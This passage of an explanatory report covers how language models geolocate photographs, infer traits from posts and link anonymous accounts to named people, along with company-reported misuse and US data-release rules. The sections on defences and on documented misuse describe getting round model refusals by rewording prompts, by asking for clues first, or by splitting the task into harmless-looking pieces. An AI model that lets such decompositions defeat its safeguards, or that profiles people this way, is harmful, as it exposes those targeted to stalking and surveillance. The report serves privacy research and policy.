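Shi and colleagues also examined which clues appeared in the model's explanations of its correct answers. For answers within a kilometre of the true location, 69% of the explanations included signs and 66% included small street fixtures. For answers that were right only to within about 200 km, the most common clues were the type of environment, the plants and the climate. These explanations may not match how the model reached its answers.

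### Language models against image search

Investigators could already look for a photograph's location with reverse image search tools such as Google Lens, which compare the picture's colours, shapes and textures with those of pictures online. This works well only if someone has published the same photograph or a very similar one.

Bellingcat, the investigative group that wrote the Strava guide, compared the two approaches in June 2025. It tested 20 language models on 25 of its staff's travel photographs, with Google Lens as the control. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) reports that a few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Lens and the rest did worse. In a similar test two years earlier, chatbots had struggled.

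Two months later, Bellingcat repeated the test with 24 models and the 20 photographs it had not yet published. It scored each answer from 0 for no attempt to 10 for an accurate and specific place. According to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, Google's AI Mode, a search tool that uses a language model, did best. GPT-5 did worse than o4-mini-high, OpenAI's best older model, which OpenAI had just removed from its menu. Newer models are not always better at this, although later tests show clear progress overall.

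Bellingcat's comparison had no human baseline. It also had few photographs, so a couple of lucky answers could change the order of the models.

### Everyday photographs

*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested selfies and pictures of homes, which are more sensitive than holiday pictures. Its dataset, DoxBench, consists of 500 photographs that the team took with iPhones in six parts of California, including more than 100 staged scenes. A guess counted as precise if it fell within 564 metres of the true location, the radius California's privacy law uses to define "precise geolocation". A circle of that radius covers about one square kilometre.

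For comparison, 268 untrained people, who could search the internet, tried to locate the same photographs. The table shows results for the people and some of the models, each allowed one guess per photograph. The median covers only the photographs that each one answered, and the last column counts all the photographs.

| Who guessed | Answered | Median error | Within 564 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 99% | 37 km | 6.0% |
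| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 9% | 1.0 km | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |

GPT-5 located nearly three times as many photographs as GPT-4o. GPT-4o's median error was about a tenth of GPT-5's, but it answered only the easy photographs.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found about three times as many places as the untrained people. The untrained people's median error of 37 km is surprisingly small, which suggests that they knew or quickly guessed that the pictures came from California. The researchers deliberately included house numbers and licence plates in some scenes, so the scores may be higher than for typical photographs.

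The average share of precise guesses was 11 percentage points lower for pictures of private homes than for pictures of people in public places, and another three points lower when the picture showed both a home and a person. The 2025 models did worst on pictures in which the clue was a reflection, with only 3.5% of guesses precise. Luo and colleagues included these because of a 2019 case in which a stalker in Japan, without using a language model, found a singer's home from the reflection in her eyes in a selfie.

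Shi and colleagues' 525 photographs came from all over the world. They left out famous landmarks and anything that directly gave the location away. GPT-5-mini's median error was 29 km. Gemini 3 Flash did better:

| Distance from the true place | Share of Gemini 3 Flash's guesses |
|---|---|
| Within 1 km | 25.7% |
| Within 25 km | 58.5% |
| Within 200 km | 78.9% |
| Within 2,500 km | 94.9% |

The method's median error was 9 km, but its mean error was 521 km because a few guesses were on the wrong side of the world. Shi and colleagues compared it with other automated methods rather than with people. All but 46 of the photographs came from collections that were already public, so some of them, with their coordinates, may have been in the models' training data.

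The cost was under 20 cents a photograph, or $95 for the whole set. A skilled person who needed an hour for each photograph would take 13 weeks. But a user cannot tell from the answer alone which quarter of the guesses are good. Even a guess within a kilometre leaves about three square kilometres to search, which in a suburb could contain a few thousand homes.

Both studies gave the model a single photograph and no information about the person. An attacker could use more than one, and PC Gamer's *There's no need to overshare on social media* raised the possibility of giving ChatGPT someone's whole feed. Several uncertain guesses that agree are much better evidence than one, so the studies' scores probably understate the risk to people who post often.

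### Expert players are still ahead

The newest comparison with experts, by Mao and colleagues at Berkeley in November 2026, tested 23 models in a copy of Street View where they could turn, zoom and walk along the road but could not search the web. The 282 tasks included 42 rounds from the finals of the 2023 and 2024 GeoGuessr world championships. The better of the two finalists' guesses in each round averaged 4,770 points, equivalent to an error of 70 km. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352, equivalent to 207 km.

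The comparison is slightly unfair to both sides. The players had one minute a round, while the models could take up to 40 steps. But the players could mark their guess on a map, and the models had to type coordinates. Taking the better of two guesses also makes the human result look stronger than a single expert's would.

Many of the low scores came from models not answering. Across all models, nearly 46% of the championship rounds scored zero, mostly because the model ran out of steps or replied that the location was unknown. On the 80 other places the researchers chose, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 scored higher per answer than GPT-5.4, which answered every time, but far lower overall.

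Finding a particular object nearby was much harder than estimating a location. In another 80 tasks, the models had to move around and, for example, read a shop's name or count objects along a street. The best models got 35% right. The researchers studied four models' failures and found that the most common cause was poor reasoning about where to go, not failure to recognise what was in view.

### Well-photographed places and confident mistakes

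Language models are best at locating photographs from the places people photograph most. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) tested ten models and found that they did better in North America and Western Europe than in under-represented regions, and better on city scenes and landmarks. One reader, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, gave o3 a clear picture of a landscape in Kyrgyzstan. It guessed Colorado, more than 6,000 km away, and on a second attempt offered Australia, Europe, New Zealand and Argentina. The reader suspected that the training data had far more pictures of Colorado than of the Kyrgyz mountains.

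The tests have the same gap, because Street View has little or no coverage of mainland China and much of Russia and Africa. The Berkeley scores therefore show little about how well the models would do there. Investigators of wars and secret sites often need to locate photographs taken in those places.

The models are also often confident when they are wrong. Willison found that Gemini 2.5 Pro placed one of his pictures on the patio of a particular restaurant in the wrong town. If a model settles on the wrong country early, it then considers only streets in that country, which may explain some of the very large errors in Shi and colleagues' results.

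Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports a test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked seven chatbots for the place, date and photographer of ten published press photographs. Only 14 of 280 answers were completely right. This task was harder than geolocation alone, and the chatbots did best on the place. Given a photograph of a flood in Valencia, Grok relied on a person's "Venice Beach" shirt and answered Venice, Italy. Copilot claimed to have read the picture's metadata, although the file had none, and to have run several image searches. It gave the wrong country and an invented photographer.

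An investigator can check a model's answer by looking for features of the photograph that do not fit the place it named. One of Bellingcat's test pictures showed a hotel on a Dutch beach with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Several models gave the location as Scheveningen, which also has a Ferris wheel. An investigator would look up a picture of Scheveningen, see that its wheel stands on a pier, and reject the answer. The photograph was taken in Noordwijk.

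The check also has to use evidence from outside the model, such as satellite images or other people's photographs of the same place, because the model can invent its evidence, as Copilot did. Willison (2025) posted a remark by Bellingcat's Eliot Higgins, who compared the newer models to an electric whisk, which is faster than a hand whisk, but "you've got to check if your peaks are stiff" either way. His colleague Foeke Postma told Columbia Journalism Review that he uses the models to interpret details he might not notice himself. A journalist has to do this check before publishing, but a stalker who doesn't mind going to the wrong house can skip it.

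### What the companies have done

When OpenAI first let its models read images, its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) listed geolocation as a privacy concern, but noted that the model usually could not narrow a location down further than a city. That limit is no longer reassuring, because GPT-5-mini, a small and cheap model, placed one in six photographs within a kilometre of where they were taken.

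In April 2025 ChatGPT users noticed how good the new models were at working out where a photograph was taken, and PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo* (2025) reported worries about stalking. OpenAI told TechCrunch that the ability was useful for accessibility, research and emergency response. It said it had trained the models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, had added safeguards against identifying private people in images, and was watching for abuse.

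OpenAI's safety report on o3 and o4-mini shows strong safeguards against identifying people. Both models handled every ordinary request correctly, and o3 did so in 95% of cases where testers tried to get around the refusal. The report's image tests did not cover requests for a location, which is a serious gap because a stalker usually knows who the victim is and wants the address. In DoxBench, the version of o3 released the same month as the report gave an address for 81% of the photographs.

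Anthropic's Claude models answered far less often, between 9% and 24% of the time. But when Luo and colleagues asked the models to list the visible clues first, Claude Opus 4 gave answers for 94% of the photographs it had previously left unanswered, though only 4% of those answers were precise. Other defences also did badly. Llama Guard 4, a program that screens for dangerous requests, passed the pictures as safe. When given written instructions to protect privacy, the models refused harmless questions and still answered some risky ones.

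A company probably couldn't do much better by looking at the picture alone, because an aid worker trying to find a missing person, a journalist checking a war photograph and a stalker can all send the same kind of picture with the same question. It could perhaps be stricter about private homes, which journalists seldom need to locate, but that rule would also cover pictures of damaged houses in war zones.

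### Changing the clues before posting

The person posting a picture can also blur a sign in it, but this helps only partly because the model can use the remaining clues. When Shi and colleagues removed the revealing details from their photographs, GPT-5-mini still placed 10.9% of them within a kilometre of the true location, down from 17.0%.

Their own defence, GeoShift, changes the clues instead of removing them. It picks a false location with a similar climate and landscape, then has an image editor alter about three small details per picture to match. The share of pictures located to within a kilometre fell to 2.5% for GPT-5-mini and from 25.7% to 3.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, whose median error rose from 9 km to 1,156 km. Protecting a picture cost about six cents, a third of the cost of locating it. Attacks designed to get around the defence recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

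It protects only photographs that people think to edit before posting, not pictures already online or posted by somebody else. It also works by planting false evidence in a photograph that looks untouched, so someone could use the same method to pass off a picture of one war as a picture of another. An investigator who checked only the signs and street furniture might well believe it.

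## Identifying people from what they write online

Comments written under an invented name can reveal who the writer is, because remarks about work, children and the drive home can identify someone when taken together. Practical obscurity protected most of these writers, because reading years of someone's posts takes hours.

### Guessing traits from comments

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested how well language models could infer personal traits from online comments. They gathered comments by 520 Reddit users and labelled eight traits by hand, including location, age, occupation and income, wherever the comments revealed them. GPT-4 was the best of the nine models they tried. Its first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It was right about location in 86% of cases and about income in 63%,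 though only 40 incomes were labelled.

The clues were often small. One user complained about always getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn" at a junction on the way to work. GPT-4 inferred from this that the user was in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

Two people spent a week labelling the profiles, 112 hours in total, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 finished in 27.5 minutes for about $20, or under four cents a profile compared with $4.30 for the labellers. It processed eight profiles at once, and one at a time it might have needed nearly four hours, still about 30 times as fast as the labellers.

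These accuracy figures probably overstate how well GPT-4 would have done on an ordinary user. Staab and colleagues used comments only from 381 forums likely to reveal traits, such as those for particular cities. They also scored GPT-4 only on traits a person had labelled with some certainty, so the figures don't show how often it would invent an income for someone who had never hinted at one. On the other hand, the labellers could see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine, and GPT-4 could do neither.

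Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, went further and let the model decide what to look for. Their system, AutoProfiler, uses four LLM agents to plan the search, fetch posts, extract personal details and resolve contradictions. It found an average of 86 details about each of 250 very active Reddit users. In one example, a user worries about fitting into a Miata, a small sports car, which is a clue to the user's height. More than half of the details were sensitive but not identifying, such as health or family troubles. Fewer than 5% of the users had disclosed an explicit identifier.

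Du and colleagues checked 1,000 of the details by hand and agreed with every one that AutoProfiler had rated at least four out of five for confidence. They did not know who the users were, so they could compare the details only with the posts. The check therefore shows that the program read the posts accurately, but the users may not have been telling the truth. On a separate set of Twitter users, AutoProfiler needed about 30 seconds and 59 cents per person, and Du and colleagues estimate that a human would need an hour.

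### From traits to a name

A few ordinary facts can be nearly enough to identify someone. Suppose a city has 400,000 adults, and an account's comments reveal that its owner is a woman in her early thirties who works as a nurse and keeps snakes. About 200,000 of the adults are women, and perhaps 20,000 of those are the right age. Of these, 600 might be nurses, and three of the nurses might keep snakes. This calculation assumes that the traits are independent. Lermen and colleagues cite a finding by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney that the combination of postal code, birth date and gender is unique for 87% of Americans.

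Du and colleagues searched LinkedIn for the ten Reddit users whose details looked most identifying. Filtering by those details left fewer than five candidates for each user. For one user, location, occupation, education and gender left a single candidate, who also matched on other details such as age, but nobody confirmed that this was the right person. Users who revealed sensitive things tended to reveal fewer identifying details, so people with more to hide may already be somewhat careful.

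AutoProfiler omits matching by design, but Lermen and colleagues automated it. In their method, an LLM summarises the relevant details in an account's posts, for example as "nurse, early thirties, keeps snakes". A program turns the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers like those the Lens program used to match patches of ground, and picks the candidates with the most similar embeddings. An LLM then chooses the best match from this shortlist, or none. The system estimates how confident it is and gives an answer only above a chosen threshold.

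As in the search for Chinese missile sites, a quick first pass reduces the number of candidates, but here an LLM, not a person, examines those that remain. In one of Lermen and colleagues' tests, embeddings alone identified 4.4% of the people at 99% precision. Adding an LLM to read the shortlist raised this to 45.1%.

The method depends mainly on what people write about. Stylometry, an older technique, identifies an author by writing habits such as sentence structure and use of small words. Lermen and colleagues suggest combining the two.

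### Tests on people the researchers could already name

To measure success, Lermen and colleagues needed accounts whose owners they knew, but they did not want to expose anyone who was trying to hide. So they took accounts whose owners had named themselves and removed the identifying details, and they also split single accounts in two and tried to match the halves.

For the first kind of test, the researchers found 987 people whose accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, linked to their LinkedIn profiles. An LLM removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the accounts. Starting from each LinkedIn profile, the system then had to find that person's account among about 89,000. A stalker or an employer who knows someone's name and wants to find their secret account would face the same task.

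Another test used 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films both in the site's largest film forum and in smaller ones. Lermen and colleagues treated each user's posts in the two places as separate accounts, and showed the system only which films the user had discussed under each account, when, and what the user thought of them.

They also split users' Reddit histories into earlier and later parts, separated by a one-year gap, and had the system match 5,000 earlier parts to the right ones among 10,000 later parts. This resembles someone abandoning an account and later opening a new one.

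The baseline was the hand-built formula from the 2008 Netflix attack, adapted to each test. The table shows recall, which here means the share of people the system matched correctly.

| Test | Candidates | Formula, at 99% precision | LLM method, at 99% precision | LLM method, at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
| Film forums | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% | 8.5% |
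| History split in time | 10,000 | 0.2% | 38.4% | 67.3% |

Allowing more errors barely improved the formula's results. At 90% precision, it still found only 0.1% of the Hacker News accounts and 0.4% of the split histories.

The film fans were hard to match because nearly half of them had mentioned only one film in both places. At 90% precision, the system matched 3% of those users and 48% of the users who had mentioned ten or more of the same films.

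The 67.3% recall for split histories depends on the system comparing its proposed matches with one another to rank them by plausibility, which requires a large number of targets. Without that step, recall was 47.8%, which is closer to what someone looking for one person could expect.

### An agent with a search engine

Lermen and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, in which they gave an agent with web search a description of a person and asked it to identify that person. They tested it on 338 Hacker News users, again after removing direct identifiers. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%, and gave no name for about a quarter of them. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

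Two smaller tests on Reddit gave less consistent results. The agent named 13 of 25 academics correctly and five wrongly. Of 36 people who had asked for career advice, it named nine correctly and one wrongly. Many of the career posts were about software in general and mentioned no employer or project.

Another case of the mosaic effect involved scientists whose names had been withheld to protect them. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after redacting some details. Tianshi Li tried to identify 24 of them and found six by matching the projects they described to published papers. Lermen and colleagues' agent later named 11 of the 33 scientists who had talked about past research, and the team judged nine of the names to be right.

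The researchers say an investigator might need hours for each person, but they did not time anyone. If an investigator needed three hours per account at $30 an hour, identifying the owners of 1,000 accounts would take 3,000 hours and cost $90,000. At $2.50 per account, the agent would cost $2,500 and name about 740 people if it named them at the same rate as on Hacker News. Spending half an hour checking each name would add $11,100, about four fifths of the total, but someone willing to accuse the wrong people could skip the checks.

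By the rough test used for the earlier cases, the agent is a convenience for identifying a single account and a much greater help for identifying a thousand.

### Searching a larger crowd

As more candidates are added, more of them resemble the target. At 90% precision, the system found 68% of the Hacker News accounts among 1,000 candidates, 63% among 10,000 and 55% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to their results:

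*recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)*

Recall falls by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in candidates. If this trend continues, recall would be 45% among a million candidates and 27% among 100 million, though these projections extend far beyond the data. A similar projection for the split histories gives 35% among a million. Embeddings alone did much worse, and their trend line reaches zero before ten million candidates.

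The decline is probably this gentle because one extra detail can offset a much larger crowd. A crowd ten times larger has about ten times as many thirty-something nurses who keep snakes, but a detail that only one in ten of them shares, such as having twins, brings the number back down. Users who have revealed many details can therefore be found in larger crowds than those who have revealed few.

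### A hundred wrong names in a thousand

At 90% precision, a list of 1,000 named people includes 100 who did not write the posts. At 99% precision, it would include ten, but the system would find fewer of the real authors. For the split histories, recall fell from 67% to 38%.

The wrong names would also tend to look plausible, because the system chooses people who resemble the author. A wrongly named person may well live in the same city and have the same job and hobby. Someone who checks the list by asking whether each person fits the account will accept many of the wrong ones. A reliable check needs evidence that the system has not used, such as a photograph that appears on both the account and the person's named profile.

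The 90% also depends on the test conditions. Lermen and colleagues argue that their system should not make more wrong guesses about ordinary users than about the ones they tested, even if it makes fewer right ones. With fewer right guesses, precision would fall, because the same number of wrong names would make up a larger share of the list. Precision would also fall if many accounts had no counterpart among the candidates, whereas every account in the main tests had one. The table shows both effects with invented numbers. Its last row assumes that the system wrongly names someone for 5% of the accounts without a counterpart.

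| Situation | Accounts searched | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the tests | 1,500 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Users reveal less | 1,500 | 150 | 100 | 60% |
| One account in ten has a counterpart | 15,000 | 900 | 775 | 54% |

A searcher could restore the 90% by raising the threshold, but would need a set of similar accounts with known owners to tell how far to raise it. Some searchers would not bother. A police force looking for a dissident, for example, may regard a wrong name as a minor inconvenience because someone else suffers the consequences.

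### Which users were easy to find

People who put their LinkedIn address on their Hacker News page are not trying to hide, and they probably wrote more freely than someone with a secret would. Lermen and colleagues removed these users' names and links but kept their universities, cities and interests, and the names of colleagues they had mentioned, all details that a whistleblower might never have posted.

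A different weakness of the split histories is that both halves came from the same account. Someone with a secret second account may discuss different things there. Users also needed at least 200 comments over at least three years to be included, and the film test left out anyone whose two sets of posts had no film in common. Lermen and colleagues accept that their scores may overstate success against people who are really hiding.

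The models might also have memorized some of the accounts from their training data. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models were trained on Hacker News and Reddit, but not on LinkedIn profiles. Recall improved when the models spent longer reasoning, so memorization is unlikely to explain all of their performance.

GPT-4's existing knowledge mattered much more in one of Du and colleagues' tests, which used tweets by well-known people. They hid the names and places in the tweets, and AutoProfiler inferred details about each person from the remaining text. Given those details and a hint that the person was a public figure, GPT-4 named the right one 92% of the time. This shows that the details were distinctive, but the result may not carry over to ordinary people, about whom GPT-4 has read almost nothing.

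The tests understate the risk in other ways. AutoProfiler looks at only one site per person, although many people post on several, and some also have fitness profiles like those that exposed Macron's bodyguards. The newest models are stronger than any in these studies.

### Defences and how well they work

One defence is to delete revealing words before posting. Staab and colleagues ran the comments in their study through a commercial Microsoft tool that masks places, ages, organisations and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%, which is still high for text without place names. The tool worked best on plain statements, reducing accuracy by 41 percentage points on the easiest traits but by only eight on the hardest, where people had just dropped hints. For example, a comment that mentions a hook turn, a driving manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, can still suggest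 the city after its name is deleted. Newer tools use an LLM to rewrite the text, but Lermen and colleagues expect these to leave some clues too.

Planting false details worked well in photographs, but the closest test on text was less encouraging. Du and colleagues took comments written by invented users and replaced a tenth of them with other people's comments, and AutoProfiler's accuracy dropped only slightly. A consistent false story might work better than random noise, but a person would have to maintain it for years.

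There is better evidence that writing less about oneself helps. The film test suggests that an account is hard to match to a person's other accounts if it has little in common with them. The split histories suggest that switching to a new account protects much less if the person discusses the same things there. Lermen and colleagues advise users to ask whether a team of smart investigators could identify them from their posts and, if so, to assume that an LLM could too, but this advice comes too late for people who have already posted for ten years.

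Websites could limit how quickly anyone can download posts, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. Lermen and colleagues think this is the most effective measure in the short term, but none of these studies tested it. Their Reddit data came from bulk copies already in circulation, which new limits wouldn't remove. Du and colleagues used the sites' official download services and followed their rules. Limits would make it harder to search a whole site, but they would hardly slow an agent that needs only one user's page and a search engine.

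AI companies can train their models to refuse such requests. In 2023, Staab and colleagues found that models from OpenAI and Meta refused none of their requests, while Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's 10.7%. Upsetting topics in the comments, such as domestic violence, may have triggered many of Google's refusals. By 2026, agents in Lermen and colleagues' tests sometimes refused, but small changes to the instructions got around the refusals.

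Better refusals would not solve the problem, because each step looks like an ordinary request, such as summarising a text or comparing two descriptions, and only the whole sequence reveals the purpose. Li got past the safeguards by breaking the task into harmless-looking pieces. Anyone can also run an open-weight model on their own computer, where no company monitors its use. AutoProfiler running on Llama-3, an open-weight model, led to the right name 86% of the time in Du and colleagues' test on well-known people.

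### Documented misuse

The best evidence of misuse comes from AI companies, which can read what their customers asked for but seldom learn what happened afterwards. Several company reports describe governments, or people working for governments, profiling officials, soldiers or critics.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers accounts that the company banned between December 2025 and August 2026. One Iran-linked user, who already had a list of targets, built a tool around Claude that automatically collected public information about them. The tool profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, including some in the Israeli government. Another user, whom Anthropic linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, compiled detailed files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists. Anthropic could not confirm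 that the files reached anyone.

In a third case, a user working in line with the Chinese government's interests targeted Uyghurs who had joined the new Syrian army. The user had copied messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, some of which may not have been public. Claude turned the messages into profiles of people who might be open to recruitment, for example because they were short of money or separated from their families. The user then offered payment for reports to people who might have access to the soldiers' units, in messages that Claude supplied in Syrian Arabic. Of the published cases, this is the closest to Lermen and colleagues' experiments, because the user also had Claude link people's identities across platforms.

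OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a less advanced attempt. Users who were probably in China asked ChatGPT how federal employees were distributed among the US states, where federal offices were, and what Voice of America presenters had discussed in interviews. They also had it draft emails from a supposed consulting firm that offered paid work to state officials and policy analysts. One user supplied screenshots of an American's LinkedIn profile so that the email could flatter its recipient. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone replied, and could not tell whether the emails were sent.

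Much of the reported profiling targeted critics of governments. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had already banned Chinese-linked users in 2025 who wanted help profiling dissidents and designing tools to monitor social media. In one of Anthropic's cases, a unit linked to Iranian security agencies used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and singled out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. In another, a commercial surveillance company apparently had Claude read social media posts in batches of about 25 and estimate each writer's location, demographic group and political leanings, with a confidence rating. Staab and colleagues had tested a very similar task three years earlier. Anthropic believes the company's product was still at the pilot stage.

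Anthropic says that a Chinese unit that watches religious groups once needed many teams of analysts but had shrunk to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. The unit's files on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist and other religious figures included a section on anything that could be used as leverage against them.

Refusals stopped only some of this work. Claude declined to produce a weekly report for a user connected to the Chinese police, but after another prompt it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to control. It also refused the Iranian units' overt requests for profiles and propaganda, but helped with much of their surveillance software, including a tool for unmasking users of a messaging app. ChatGPT did better in a case reported in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the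 US* (2026). When asked to design a system to collect posts by "key persons", it gave general advice on storing data and none on collecting it.

In most of these cases, the users already knew whom they were interested in. The model saved them the work of gathering, translating and sorting what those people had said. The published reports describe fewer attempts to link an anonymous account to its owner. This may be because such attempts are rare, or because a request to compare two profiles looks harmless to the companies' monitors.

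The reports also cover only customers whom the companies caught on their own services. A consultant for Mali's state intelligence agency used Claude to design a system that could produce a file on anyone from a phone number, and Anthropic banned the account. But the finished system used language models on the agency's own computers, so the ban did not shut it down.

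## How governments judge whether public data is safe to release

AI companies can ban a customer who misuses a model, but by then the data is already public. Governments can act earlier, because they publish a great deal of data themselves and can decide beforehand whether it is safe to release. An official can judge each item alone or consider what it reveals when combined with other public data. The United States has rules and tests for both approaches, most of them older than the language models that can now combine the data.

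### Judging one dataset at a time

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies hurriedly took some maps and databases offline, fearing that terrorists would use them. Two mapping agencies, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the US Geological Survey, then asked the research organisation RAND how dangerous such data was. RAND's report, *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004), concluded that very little of it would have helped an attacker.

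One proposed method has an official apply three filters in order. The first is whether the data would help someone choose, locate or plan an attack on a target. The second is whether an attacker could easily get the same information elsewhere, for example from another publisher or by visiting the target. Data that would not help an attacker, or that is easily available elsewhere, stays public. For the remaining data, the official considers whether the security gained by restricting it would outweigh what the public would lose.

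The team searched more than 5,000 federal websites and picked out the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive information about important sites. They judged fewer than 6% of these useful to an attacker, and fewer than 1% (at most six datasets) both useful and unavailable elsewhere. Agencies had already withdrawn those six or fewer. The team found no dataset that was essential to an attacker. Because they had selected the most suspicious-looking data, these percentages would probably be lower across all federal datasets.

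RAND's full report, *Mapping the Risks*, shows how the second filter worked for an oil platform off southern California. A federal website gave its location, the water depth and a picture. Withdrawing that page would have achieved nothing, because nautical charts and a county website gave the same facts, and ships need the charts to avoid hitting the platform. Other sources gave more detail. A diving magazine described the swimming conditions around the platform, a geologists' tour group had posted more detailed photographs, and a television episode filmed there showed the inside.

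The third filter matters most for data such as the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal list of the dangerous chemicals that industrial plants release. An attacker might use it to choose a plant to attack. But communities use it to prepare for spills, and RAND credits the publicity with pushing many companies to pollute less. An environmental group also built a website that combined the inventory with hundreds of other datasets and let people compare pollution by postal code.

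Nobody had properly measured what the public gains from access to such information, so the third filter amounts to a reminder that officials should consider the people who would lose that access. RAND still considered this approach better than the rushed decisions of 2001, and suggested that agencies reconsider some of the datasets they had withdrawn.

### How cheap analysis changes the test

The RAND study excluded sensitive information that someone might create by combining sources. RAND acknowledged that an attacker could do this but gave officials no way to test for it.

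In 2004 this was a sensible limit. The 629 datasets make 197,506 pairs, and at ten minutes a pair a reviewer would need almost 33,000 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work. If a language model could compare two summaries for a cent, comparing all the pairs would cost about $2,000. If it wrongly flagged 1% of them, a person could check the false alarms in about 330 hours. The price and error rate are invented, but one office can now realistically review all the pairs, although checking the datasets against everything else in public is still out of reach.

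The researchers did look at some combinations that agencies had made themselves. About 40% of the datasets they rated as low or medium significance were tools, such as a housing department website that showed where people lived in relation to toxic sites. They thought such tools might help an attacker choose a better target, but that most could be reproduced with simple analysis. Language models can now do that analysis, which makes the tools even easier to reproduce, so restricting a tool protects little if the data behind it stays public.

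As more information becomes easy to find, fewer datasets count as unavailable elsewhere, so the second filter leads to more releases. This is correct for a single publisher, because withholding what anyone can find elsewhere protects nothing. But if ten offices publish the same fact, each can justify keeping it public because the other nine do, and the fact stays public even if all ten would rather withdraw it.

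RAND found that information for locating a target was abundant but that detailed, current information for planning an attack was scarce, so attackers would rely on direct observation, textbooks and people who knew the type of facility. The finding about planning is probably the study's most outdated. Today a fitness app can show where guards run, AIS ship tracking shows a ship's speed and course, and satellite companies sell recent pictures of most places. Someone can study these from another country without the risk of being caught near the site.

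The 2004 study's conclusion probably still holds for a dam or a refinery, because its location was never secret and satellite images do not show its control room. The same three filters would flag far more data about ships, aircraft and soldiers, which the study did not focus on.

### Classifying a combination

US law also has a rule for facts that are harmless alone but sensitive together. Under section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009), officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship. That association or relationship must meet the order's usual standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it.

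To classify information under the ordinary standards, an official with the right authority must decide that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The order forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. Officials also must not classify information if they have significant doubt about the need, although nobody can enforce that rule in court.

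Courts have accepted for decades that unclassified information can be sensitive when combined. The Justice Department's guide to the Freedom of Information Act cites a 1982 decision that upheld the classification of a compilation about Army combat units. In another case, a court held that unclassified statements in a classified report could stay secret as part of the whole.

The rule would not have helped the island in the opening section, even if the island were American. A federal coast guard could classify a file that combined its own fuel records, crew rotas and maintenance plans. But the order covers only information that the federal government owns, produces or controls. That excludes the harbour office's bookings and the newspaper's profile, which together already suggest when the boat goes out.

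The parts of a classified compilation remain unclassified, so different offices can release them separately. The rule on classifying compilations protects a secret only if someone notices that the parts reveal it when combined.

### The mosaic argument in court

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, but its first exemption lets the agency withhold records that are properly classified. When a requester sues, the agency sometimes defends its refusal by citing the mosaic effect, an argument lawyers call the mosaic theory.

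The Justice Department uses a fictional example in its training slides to show how the mosaic theory differs from the compilation rule. A compilation involves only the government's own items, while the mosaic theory also counts what outsiders already know. In the example, an official named Faisal is processing a request for a log of tracking numbers, each of which contains an abbreviation for a place and has a date beside it. Neither the numbers nor the whole log is classified, but Faisal realises that a reader could combine the places and dates with public information and learn something damaging.

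Some of these claims are convincing. In a 2017 case described in the Justice Department's guide, a court accepted that an expert could identify a country left blank in an alphabetical list. For example, if such a list read Chad, then a blank, then China, the missing name could only be Chile.

In 1982 FBI director William Webster described a bureau test called Operation Mosaic and explained how people could combine released records with other records or their own knowledge to expose sources and investigations. Decades later a researcher, Ryan Shapiro, requested the files on the test. The FBI's search at first listed 28 files as relevant or possibly relevant, but the bureau then told him it had none. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* that the FBI had not adequately explained the discrepancy, and sent the case back to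 the lower court.

The most influential criticism of the mosaic theory is *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), which David Pozen wrote as a law student at Yale. He found that agencies had begun to use the theory more aggressively after September 2001. Pozen considered it essentially valid, but argued that agencies and courts had applied it in ways that nobody could disprove, that conflicted with the act's text and purpose, and that invited abuse. He wanted judges to examine such claims more closely. In *The Mosaic Theory* (2010), Jameel Jaffer likewise called the theory uncontroversial as a fact about the world, but noted that people usually offer it as an argument.

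An agency's claim that a record could reveal a secret when combined with other information is hard to disprove, because almost any record could matter to someone who has the right additional information. The requester cannot see the record, and the agency can say that identifying the other information would itself reveal the secret. Judges are also reluctant to overrule officials on national security.

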